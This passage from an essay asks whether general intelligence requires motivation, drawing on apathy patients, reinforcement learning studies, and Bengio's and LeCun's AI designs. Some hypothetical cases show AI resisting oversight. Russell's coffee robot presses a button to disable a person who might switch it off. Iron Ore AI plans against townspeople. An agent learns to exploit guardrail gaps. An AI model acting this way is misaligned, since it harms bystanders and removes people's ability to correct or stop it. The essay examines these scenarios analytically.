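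These patients still seem to have the relevant beliefs. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes and stopped. He realised that he was drowning and knew that a few kicks would bring him to the surface, but he stayed at the bottom until his daughter jumped in to save him. With an ordinary desire to live, he would have acted on that knowledge.

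The emptiness may not always extend to sleep. When Isabelle Arnulf and her colleagues woke patients with the syndrome during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, some reported dreams (Medical Xpress, 2013). These patients' brains could therefore still produce a flow of mental images without anyone prompting them, even though their minds were blank during the day.

### How normal is their thinking?

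The police officer scored within normal limits, apart from moderate difficulty with tests of frontal lobe function. The professor had an intact memory and high intellectual functioning, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card-sorting test. In this test, a person must work out a rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice is right. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule.

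Most intelligence tests give people questions to answer. Card sorting requires them to come up with possible rules, try them, and drop the ones that don't work, which is much closer to learning from one's own activity. The professor's failure is therefore what we would expect if this kind of learning needs motivation. But a brain injury can also damage reasoning directly, so his failure might have had nothing to do with his lack of motivation.

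A patient known as LD provides some evidence for this second explanation. He was a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a coma, he neither spoke nor started any activity without a prompt. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years. Between the tests at 15 and 36 months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He began choosing films and going shopping, and said that he was dreaming again. His test results changed much less:

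| Test | 15 months | 36 months | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with visual patterns | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Verbal intelligence | 79 | 84 | 100 |
| Words recalled without cues | 15 | 13 | 39 |
| Total words recalled, including those with cues | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Card-sorting categories completed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Words produced for given letters | 3 | 9 | 16 |

LD was reasonably good at visual reasoning while he had little motivation, and he still had trouble with planning and card sorting after much of his motivation had returned. Habib cites a salesman with the opposite pattern. After two small strokes in the thalamus, another part of the same brain circuit, the salesman had problems with memory and abstract reasoning. These problems disappeared over a year, but he still lacked motivation.

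Together, the two cases suggest that motivation and reasoning depend on partly separate circuits. Riveros and colleagues think that the lower part of the basal ganglia is more important for motivation and the upper part for cognition. LD's brain damage was too widespread to settle this, and his poor results on some tests show that his intellect was also clearly impaired. But a patient's failure to find a sorting rule is weak evidence that finding one requires motivation.

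### Instructions and money

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, studied how wanting a reward leads to working for it. They compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money, depending on how hard they squeezed.

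Patients with auto-activation deficit and patients with Parkinson's disease responded similarly to instructions. They also showed similar changes in skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, when they had a chance to win money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike the Parkinson's patients, did not adjust their effort to the amount of money at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the injury had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

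The syndrome is hard to explain as a general shortage of energy, because the patients could squeeze harder when someone asked them to. The chance to win money was also an outside stimulus, so stimulation alone was not enough to produce the right response. The patients apparently needed an instruction that specified what to do. However, Parkinson's disease often causes apathy, so a response that matched the Parkinson's patients' was not necessarily normal, and a change in skin conductance doesn't establish that a patient wanted the money.

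The patients also differ from the dopamine-deficient mice. L-dopa did not help LD, although *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports another patient whom dopamine treatment did help. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine medication makes patients accept more offers of a reward for effort, whether or not they are apathetic. But *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* found that apathetic patients on the medication still responded poorly to low rewards, so a lack of dopamine does not fully explain apathy.

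### A network with changing needs

Motivation does more than start an activity. It also determines which activity makes sense at the moment, as when a thirsty animal heads for water along a path it would otherwise ignore. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, built this into a reinforcement learner by letting the value of a reward depend on a need:

subjective reward = μ × r.

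Here r is the physical reward and μ is the current motivation for it. Rats normally dislike very salty food, so μ would be −1. After a low-sodium diet, they seek it out, so μ would be +1.

The researchers placed their network in a grid of four rooms that supplied food, water, sleep and play. The need for each grew by one at every step until it reached a ceiling. Entering a room earned a reward equal to the need that had built up, which then fell to zero. The best strategy depends on the ceiling:

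| Strategy | Reward per step with a high ceiling | Reward per step with a ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between two rooms | 1 | 1 |
| Tour all four rooms | 3.33 | 0.67 |

In the tour, the network spends three steps in each room and nine steps elsewhere. When it returns, it collects rewards of 9, 0 and then 1, an average of 3.33.

A single network learned all the best strategies for ceilings from 1 to 10. Its inputs included the current needs and the ceiling, so changing the ceiling changed its behaviour at once without changing its learned settings. With a ceiling of 15, which it had never encountered, the network toured the rooms with an extra stop in one of them and earned 3.36 per step, slightly more than the ordinary tour.

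For comparison, Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks that received no information about their needs. Only one learned to tour the rooms, although touring was best in most of the tests. Thirteen did worse than random movement. *Equipping artificial intelligence with motivation* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) presents the research as a possible step towards general intelligence.

But these 41 networks were not unmotivated in the way the patients were, because they had the same changing needs and learned from the same rewards. They lacked information about those needs, so they couldn't tell when a distant room had become more valuable than a near one. Their failure is good evidence that a system with changing needs benefits from keeping track of them, but it isn't evidence that a system without needs would be unintelligent.

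The motivation input can also come from outside the network. In another experiment, a network had to find a short route through several target cities, and the motivation input marked the cities it had not yet visited. It found the shortest route in 82% of tests, and its routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest ones. A separate "manager" network could learn to supply the motivation with almost no loss in performance. The route-finder was then rather like a patient with auto-activation deficit, because it could reach a goal but got the goal from outside.

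### Does the neocortex need reward to think?

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and the author of *A Thousand Brains*, thinks that intelligence belongs to the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up about three-quarters of the human brain, and that drives belong to older structures beneath it. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. For example, the neocortex predicts what a water bottle will feel like and corrects its model if the bottle turns out to be hot. A person's neocortex can also represent that she is unpopular, but in Hawkins's view it has no drives of its own that would make this matter. An artificial neocortex could therefore be intelligent without wanting anything.

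Byrnes agrees that a fairly simple learning algorithm could account for most of human understanding, and he was once enthusiastic about building a system that learned only by prediction. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that reward selects thoughts as well as actions. In his view, people think a thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives.

A student trying to prove a theorem in geometry could draw another line, work backwards from the conclusion, or look for a simpler case. A system that had learned only to predict would have no good basis for choosing among these, because it would think whatever it predicted it would think next, just as it would move its arm if it predicted that it would. Reward could strengthen the habits of thought that led to proofs and weaken those that didn't.

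Byrnes thinks a system without reward could still give the kind of answer that immediately comes to mind, but it would have more trouble learning to break a hard problem into parts, brainstorm, or abandon a dead end. He allows that some system might manage these things anyway, but he is sceptical.

A related difficulty is that, by Hawkins's own account, people learn about the world mainly by moving through it. To learn the layout of a new house, they have to walk from room to room and open the doors. The neocortex can correct its model when a door opens onto a bathroom instead of the expected cupboard, but something has to lead the person to open that door. Hawkins can reply that the older brain, or someone else, could choose which doors to open. Similarly, the caffeine in the mouse experiment got the mice to explore without giving them any knowledge of the maze.

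The patients provide some support for Hawkins. They have lost most of their drive, yet they remember what they know and can use it to answer questions. The businessman's bridge is especially good evidence, since playing well requires more than recalling facts. Although he hadn't chosen to play, he could infer which cards the other players held, plan several moves and revise the plan as cards appeared.

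Their empty minds fit Byrnes's view better than Hawkins's. If people think partly because they expect their thoughts to be rewarding, damage to the brain's motivation circuits should interrupt thinking as well as action. Hawkins would still need to explain why a neocortex that understands the world should stop thinking about it when nobody is asking questions.

Byrnes's account could also explain the businessman's success at bridge. Once someone had given him the aim of winning, reward might have selected useful thoughts as usual. The grip-force results are consistent with this, because the patients still responded emotionally to money. But nobody measured whether reward was guiding the businessman's thoughts, so his success shows only that he could solve hard problems without setting himself the task.

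The location of the injuries also makes it hard to decide between the two views. Hawkins separates the neocortex from the rest of the brain, but the neocortex works in loops with the thalamus and basal ganglia. Byrnes groups the cortex with part of the basal ganglia as a learning system, and separates both from the hypothalamus and brainstem. By his division, a patient with damaged basal ganglia may have lost part of the system that learns and thinks while keeping the sources of hunger and other drives, so such a patient is not a clear example of a working intellect without drives.

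### Knowledge acquired before the injury

All these patients acquired most of their knowledge while they were motivated. The professor had spent decades getting up early to work, and the businessman presumably learned bridge because he enjoyed it or wanted to win. Their abilities after the injury are good evidence that a person can use intelligence with little motivation of their own, but much weaker evidence that anyone could become intelligent with so little motivation.

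The mouse experiment bears more directly on this question, because the mice learned something new without dopamine. But they learned only where to find food in a simple maze, and they were alive to do so because earlier doses of L-dopa had kept them eating.

Researchers could learn more by teaching patients something difficult after their injuries. One patient who had never played bridge could have daily lessons with a teacher who started each practice session and set the problems. A second could receive the same books and cards but no prompts. If the first became a good player and the second never opened a book, other people's instructions would have replaced motivation in learning a complex skill. Even then, the first patient would have learned to speak, count and recognise other people's intentions in childhood, while still motivated.

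## Can a system be generally intelligent without goals of its own?

Machines offer a cleaner test than brain-damaged patients of whether something can become intelligent without motivation, because engineers decide what a machine learns from and whether it has goals. But people who define intelligence differently could disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent.

### Is the link true by definition?

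In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express this as a sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the system's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the policy would earn there on average. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has 1/1,024.

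By this definition, a system that pursues nothing has little intelligence, because it earns reward only by luck. The goals a system pursues don't have to be its own, though. The reward in each environment defines a goal, and the best system works out what brings reward there and pursues that. The definition therefore favours a system that will take up any goal over one that already has its own. A system with a fixed goal of collecting stamps, for example, would do badly wherever stamps earned nothing.

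A philosophy thesis by Guan, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, objects to a leading textbook's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine that performs well for given ends, because good performance doesn't require intelligence. A student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner may get rich because local house prices happen to rise. Legg and Hutter could reply that the student and the homeowner would fail in other environments. Guan instead proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations that generate further ones, together with the ability to adapt, which makes motivation part of the definition even more directly.

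Other definitions of intelligence don't include motivation. The forum post *LINK* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, as once describing intelligence as the ability to predict events more accurately and further ahead than others can. Hawkins similarly defines it as learning a model of the world. A weather-forecasting program has a little intelligence in this sense, although it doesn't act on its forecasts. Anyone who accepts such a definition and still thinks that general intelligence needs motivation has to argue for the connection.

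### Desires that apply in many situations

Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue for a connection between desires and general agency, which is the ability to act in many different kinds of situation. Their argument has five steps:

1. To act, a system needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, and a better map can't supply a destination.
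2. A system is a general agent only to the extent that its desires are productive, meaning that they can direct its behaviour in a diverse set of situations.
3. A system can get a new desire only from a desire it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. No desire can produce another that is more productive than itself.
5. So a system with only narrow desires can't turn itself into a general agent, however much it learns.

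A rabbit's hunger is a productive desire. When the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere it would produce a different desire. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn, but no desire for anything off the board. The third step relies on the distinction in Pober's Boston example that observing the world can correct a belief but not a desire.

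The argument is about agency more than intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg define intelligence as the ability to change the world in line with one's desires, so AlphaZero is superintelligent at chess but lacks the generality of a cat, which is not superintelligent. They want to rule out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a specialised system becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at its task.

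AlphaZero fits their conclusion well. The same training method produced expert play at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but engineers set up each game and trained a separate network for it. More chess training would never have given the chess network a motivation to learn Go.

The fourth step is less secure, because how productive a desire turns out to be depends on what else the system believes. Jebari and Lundborg themselves imagine Iron Ore AI, a machine that wants only to make pig iron from ore. While it knows very little, it looks like a specialised tool. When it learns that there is ore under people's towns and that people would resist being moved, it starts to plan against them. Its desire was productive all along, but nobody could have seen this from its earlier behaviour. AlphaZero doesn't try to talk people into playing chess, which Jebari and Lundborg take as a sign that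 it has no desire to win matches. But AlphaZero has no beliefs about people, so it would behave the same way even if it had that desire.

They reply that people read broad desires into machines that have very narrow ones. A thermostat, in their view, is only disposed to send a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. It has no desire for a comfortable room, which is why it does nothing about the blinds on a sunny day. A robot vacuum cleaner may simply turn at a random angle whenever it bumps into something. They think only someone who wanted a general agent would build Iron Ore AI, though they don't fully defend this claim.

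Jebari and Lundborg make a similar reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, who describes a game-playing program that learns to keep its character away from a wolf, because a dead character can't rescue sheep. They say that the program has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, and would not avoid a different predator. This may be true of a program trained on a single maze, but the CoinRun agents learned to avoid hazards across 100,000 different levels, and no single sequence of moves would have worked on all of them. Varied training can give a system broader tendencies than Jebari and Lundborg allow for, although they could count the training as an outside influence.

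A system that takes its goals from instructions is a harder case than AlphaZero. Suppose engineers build a robot butler with one standing desire, to do whatever its owner asks. When she asks for tea, it wants to make tea, and when she asks it to mend a bicycle, it wants to mend the bicycle. The standing desire is extremely productive because it can direct the butler's behaviour in as many situations as she can describe, so the butler is a general agent by Jebari and Lundborg's definition.

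Whether the butler has goals of its own depends on what it does when she wants nothing. A butler that wanted to carry out as many requests as possible would follow her around asking for more, and might even break the bicycle again to get another request. One that wanted only to carry out her current request would stand quietly in the kitchen. Both could make tea and mend bicycles equally well. A productive desire therefore gives a system a goal while it is working, but that goal need not keep it active between tasks.

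### A predictor without aims

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to build a system called Scientist AI that understands the world but has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to the general-purpose agents AI companies are developing. In January 2026, he told Fortune that he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

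*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's central component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner would reach by starting with certain prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data.

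The data need special preparation, because most text records what somebody claimed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. A language model learns to predict what such people would write next. The Predictor would learn to explain why they wrote it, and would also have to estimate whether each claim was true. Even if many people said the Earth was flat, the best explanation might be that they belonged to a group with false beliefs. Bengio thinks that language models pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating people, and that reinforcement learning then gives them further goals.

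The Predictor's training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that engineers never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people see its predictions. Suppose, for example, that a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a system publicly forecasts 20%, but a 99% chance if it forecasts 99%, because customers will panic. Either forecast would be correct once published. The average squared error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second. A system that learned from its errors after the event would therefore score better by forecasting 99%, which would almost certainly make the bank fail.

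The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so it gets no such benefit. Engineers can add what happened to the bank to the data for a later training run, but only as one more fact to explain. The Predictor can still estimate what each forecast would cause. Separate code, called the scaffold, then selects which forecast to publish, using criteria that people have written down and can inspect. The Predictor has no preferences, so if the bank is to survive, those criteria have to favor its survival.

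A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that to pursue a difficult and harmful goal, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few possible predictors do this. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training begins to favour some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But the proof doesn't establish how large R and C are. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful results, though they accept that training could favour dangerous predictors by coincidence.

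The design also bears on Byrnes's claim that a system needs reward to think through hard problems. Scientist AI's Explainer would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess. Training would improve these statements based on how well they helped explain the data, so the Explainer's standard for choosing thoughts would be accuracy about a fixed body of evidence. This is a plausible way to get reasoning without any preference about the state of the world. But the proposal is still theoretical, and nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that reasons as well as the best systems trained on reward.

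Even a successful Scientist AI would have a training objective, so it would fit the weakest of the three readings of "needs motivation". It would be a counterexample to the other two, because it would have no goal while answering a question or between questions. But it would leave the problem of choosing its data to people or to the scaffold.

### Objectives that people supply

LeCun wants to build the goals in. His "objective-driven" design is a model-based system. According to a set of slides by LeCun (2023), it uses its world model to search for the actions with the lowest total cost:

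total cost = task cost + sum of guardrail costs along the way.

The task cost measures how far the result is from what people asked for. The guardrail costs apply to every state the system would pass through. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a room. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes close to a crawling baby, and the longer route takes 15. If each second costs 1 and coming within a metre of a person costs 100, the direct route costs 110 and the longer one 15, so the robot takes the longer route. But if the designers forgot to include a cost for hurting cats, the robot would have no reason to avoid a sleeping cat's tail.

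LeCun accepts that such machines would have something like feelings. The Decoder reports that he defines emotions as the anticipation of outcomes, so a system that predicts whether an action will help or hinder its goal has a functional equivalent of emotions.

Bengio and LeCun publicly disagreed about the two designs in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Bengio compared Scientist AI to the laws of physics, in that it would make its predictions whatever their consequences and people would decide how to use them. LeCun responded in a post, reproduced by the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that large language models are unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely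 imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

LeCun's claim is false if it covers every useful system. A tide table has no objective, yet a sailor can use it to avoid running aground. LeCun is right that somebody must have an objective before a prediction can be useful, but here the sailor has it. His claim is stronger for a system that must act without a person to interpret its predictions. If "objective" includes a training objective, Scientist AI has one and so isn't a counterexample.

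The designs are also more alike than the exchange suggests. LeCun's world model only predicts, and it has no goal until someone adds a cost function to score the outcomes it predicts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that he had overemphasized the absence of agency. An honest predictor can become an agent if people ask it which actions would achieve a goal.

For example, suppose a plumber's robot asks the Predictor about three ways to fix a leak.

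| Repair | Probability of stopping the leak | Probability of damaging the gas pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Tape the joint | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Replace the joint | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Weld the joint | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the robot rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of damage and chooses the best of the rest, it will replace the joint. The Predictor still has no goal concerning the leak, but the robot as a whole now chooses actions that lead to a dry floor. LeCun's design would reach the same decision by adding up costs.

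Neither LeCun nor Bengio thinks that a useful machine must have goals that nobody gave it, but they disagree about how to keep a machine's goals under control. LeCun trusts designers to write objectives and guardrails that the system can't escape. Bengio doubts that anyone can define harm in a formula, so he wants a predictor to assess it from descriptions in ordinary language. He also worries that a separately trained agent could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly allows, so he proposes training the two together to prevent this.

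### Why tools might turn into agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but it doesn't try to make anyone follow it. A much more intelligent program could give advice about medicine or engineering in the same way.

Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools. They would have an economic advantage, because a person who must approve every action slows the system down. A company that let its trading program buy and sell directly would beat a competitor whose program only gave advice. Agents should also be better at learning and thinking, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on.

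A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, to within one degree. She needs 1,023 tests if she fixes all the temperatures in advance, but only ten if she starts at 512 and uses each result to halve the remaining range. A system that learned from whatever measurements other people published might wait a long time for the ones it needed.

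Gwern's argument is good evidence that a system benefits from choosing its own observations. But the chemist could use a very simple program that always tests the middle of the remaining range. The program chooses its data almost perfectly and stops when the range is one degree wide. It has a rule for picking the next test and, at most, a goal that ends with the search. MAGELLAN's formula similarly chose what the learner practiced without giving it a long-term goal.

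Halving works because the problem is so well defined. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding which experiment would best help to cure a disease, so engineers would want a system to learn how to choose. Training it on the results of long research projects would reward it for the effects of its actions, and it might learn to pursue results in ways they hadn't anticipated. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and allow a learned component to choose which databases to search or simulations to run, but only if success means a better prediction rather than some effect on the world. They accept that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

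Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general competence could come from a large collection of specialised services, each with a limited task, including some that develop new services. Such a collection might solve as wide a range of problems as a single agent, much as a city can produce far more kinds of things than any one resident knows how to make. Whether the collection would count as one intelligent system is partly a matter of definition.

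The economic argument has held up better than the argument about intelligence. Bengio acknowledges that companies are demanding agents, and his programme now includes an agentic version of Scientist AI. Commercial pressure explains why people build systems that pursue goals, but it doesn't show that a system without goals would understand less.

### Acting in the physical world

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that motivation is what robots are missing. AI does well with words and numbers but has struggled to control machines in homes and on streets. Suri thinks present systems can execute actions but don't really regulate them to suit the circumstances. They need to select the right kind of action for a situation and pursue it with the right intensity.

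Suri separates this from any feeling of motivation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Similarly, a person might ignore slight hunger but walk several streets in the cold for food when very hungry. Suri suggests that a deeper process in the brain produces both the feeling of hunger and the walk, although people tend to think that the feeling causes the walk. If so, a machine could have the process without the feeling.

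The worm is good evidence that motivation doesn't need much intelligence, but Suri's argument needs evidence for something closer to the reverse, that intelligence needs motivation. The argument is most convincing for a machine that has to balance several needs without help. A rover on Mars may have to wait many minutes for a reply from Earth. If it starts to slide down a slope while its battery is low and a dust storm is approaching, it must decide for itself what matters most. A fixed list of instructions would probably miss some combinations of dangers, but a system that weighed each need by its urgency could respond to them.

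Such a rover would come close to having goals of its own, because it would keep itself warm and charged between assignments, even though engineers had chosen those priorities. But it would need those goals because it has to look after a body far from any help. A program in a data centre, maintained by technicians, could answer questions about Martian geology without needing a goal of staying running. So Suri's argument applies to general intelligence only if the definition requires a system to look after itself in the physical world.

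### Wanting to dominate is a separate question

The question of whether intelligence needs goals often comes up in debates about whether intelligent machines will try to take over. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is distinct from motivation, and that being intelligent does not in itself create a desire to dominate. He says people associate the two because human intelligence evolved in a competitive species. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. Developers select systems for traits they like, which could include obedience, so AI need not become selfish as wild animals did. They add that this reasoning would not apply to systems that escaped human control and reproduced freely.

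Pinker and Boudry could both be right even if general intelligence needed goals, because a system might want to classify beetles and have no interest in ruling anyone. Pinker's definition of intelligence, finding new means to reach a goal, already includes goals, although he thinks they come from elsewhere.

The main objection to their view also assumes that the machine has a goal. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person first. If fetching the coffee gives a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot gets an average of 0.99 by ignoring the button and 1 by pressing it. It therefore presses the button,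 without any hatred, fear or love of power.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that attacking people is risky. If pressing the button led other people to stop the robot 5% of the time, the robot's expected reward would be only 0.95, so it would not press the button. LeCun added that the robot would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. He cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell saw the same example as evidence that clever designers do give powerful systems the wrong objective.

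Russell's calculation shows how a harmless goal can lead to a harmful action, but it gives no reason to think that an intelligent machine must have a goal. A system that valued no outcome above any other would gain nothing by pressing the button.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system could aim to cure diseases or to count blades of grass. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe that a sufficiently rational being would recognise what is good and therefore want it.

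| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| General intelligence needs goals | A generally intelligent system that had none |
| Intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to dominate | Proof that any highly intelligent system must want power for its own sake |
| Most goals give a capable system some reason to seek power or avoid shutdown | Proof that power and survival are useless for most goals |
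| Almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent system could have |

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent system could have, not whether it must have any, so a working Scientist AI would neither confirm nor refute it. Someone who accepts the thesis can still think that every intelligent system must have some goal, and someone who rejects it because they think reason leads to goodness can still allow that a pure predictor could be intelligent without having any goals.

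## What do large language models show?

Bengio's Scientist AI is still a proposal, but large language models already acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, without any reward for the effects of their actions. If general intelligence required learning through one's own activity, a model with no further training should have only narrow abilities. Developers then use rewards to train the model on its own attempts at tasks, so researchers can compare it before and after this training.

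### How developers train a language model

Training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text.

People wrote the text that large language models are trained on because something interested or worried them, and engineers, not the model, decided which parts to use. The text contains a great deal about volcanoes and very little about the dust on any particular windowsill, because people wanted to know about volcanoes. A model can be pretrained without any curiosity of its own partly because pretraining uses the results of people's curiosity.

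A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers, so it is still learning by imitation.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. For some tasks, people judge the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, software can often check them, and training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which trains the model to follow one worked solution to a problem. Reinforcement learning lets the model try different lines of reasoning and strengthens those that reach the right answer.

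One common method has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, training then strengthens the correct answers in proportion to 0.75 and weakens the others in proportion to 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So this method only works on problems the model already solves occasionally.

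### What a model can do before any reward

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience, but they accept that human data gave language models their breadth. Earlier reinforcement learners had mastered backgammon, Go, poker and many video games, each with a clear reward in a simulated world, but they did not go on to solve open-ended real-world problems. A single language model, by contrast, could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents.

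The models people use every day have usually been through all three stages, so their breadth alone doesn't show what pretraining contributed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by applying reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models, without fine-tuning them first, and testing them on 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct before reinforcement learning | Correct afterwards |
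|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 76.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 46.2% | 59.3% |

Each model gained about 13 percentage points but already had most of its ability. Reward mattered more on harder problems. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the smaller Qwen model improved from 10.0% to 19.3%.

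A pretrained model solves problems without ever having received a reward, whereas the brain-injured patients acquired most of their knowledge while they were motivated. But the model learned from text written by people who did have motivation, and that text may have included solutions to very similar problems. Sutton complains that language models are a poor basis for science because nobody knows exactly what information they have already been given.

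### Does reward create new abilities?

Reward might give a model new abilities or make it use its existing ones more reliably. To distinguish these, researchers let the model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

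1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on one problem to 90%, but makes the model stop using the only approach that worked on the other.

| Version | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

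The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but the pretrained model can solve more problems if someone is willing to check 256 answers to each.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many models before and after training with reward. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The original models could also produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, though less often. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward had made the models more efficient without giving them fundamentally new ways to reason. Training a model to imitate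 a stronger model's solutions, however, could teach it new ones.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, reinforcement learning helps no matter how many attempts the model gets.

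Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among 25 easier problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they found correct reasoning at least once for 24. For the trained model's own set of 25 such problems, they found it for 23. On the AIME problems, they found correct reasoning for five of six with the original model and four of six with the trained one. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but these samples are small.

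Another reply is that reward can build new skills from old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will succeed in about one attempt in three.

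Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so saying that a model "could already" solve a problem means little without a limit on attempts. For a person who needs an answer today, an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in three is as good as a new ability.

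### Where the trained model chooses differently

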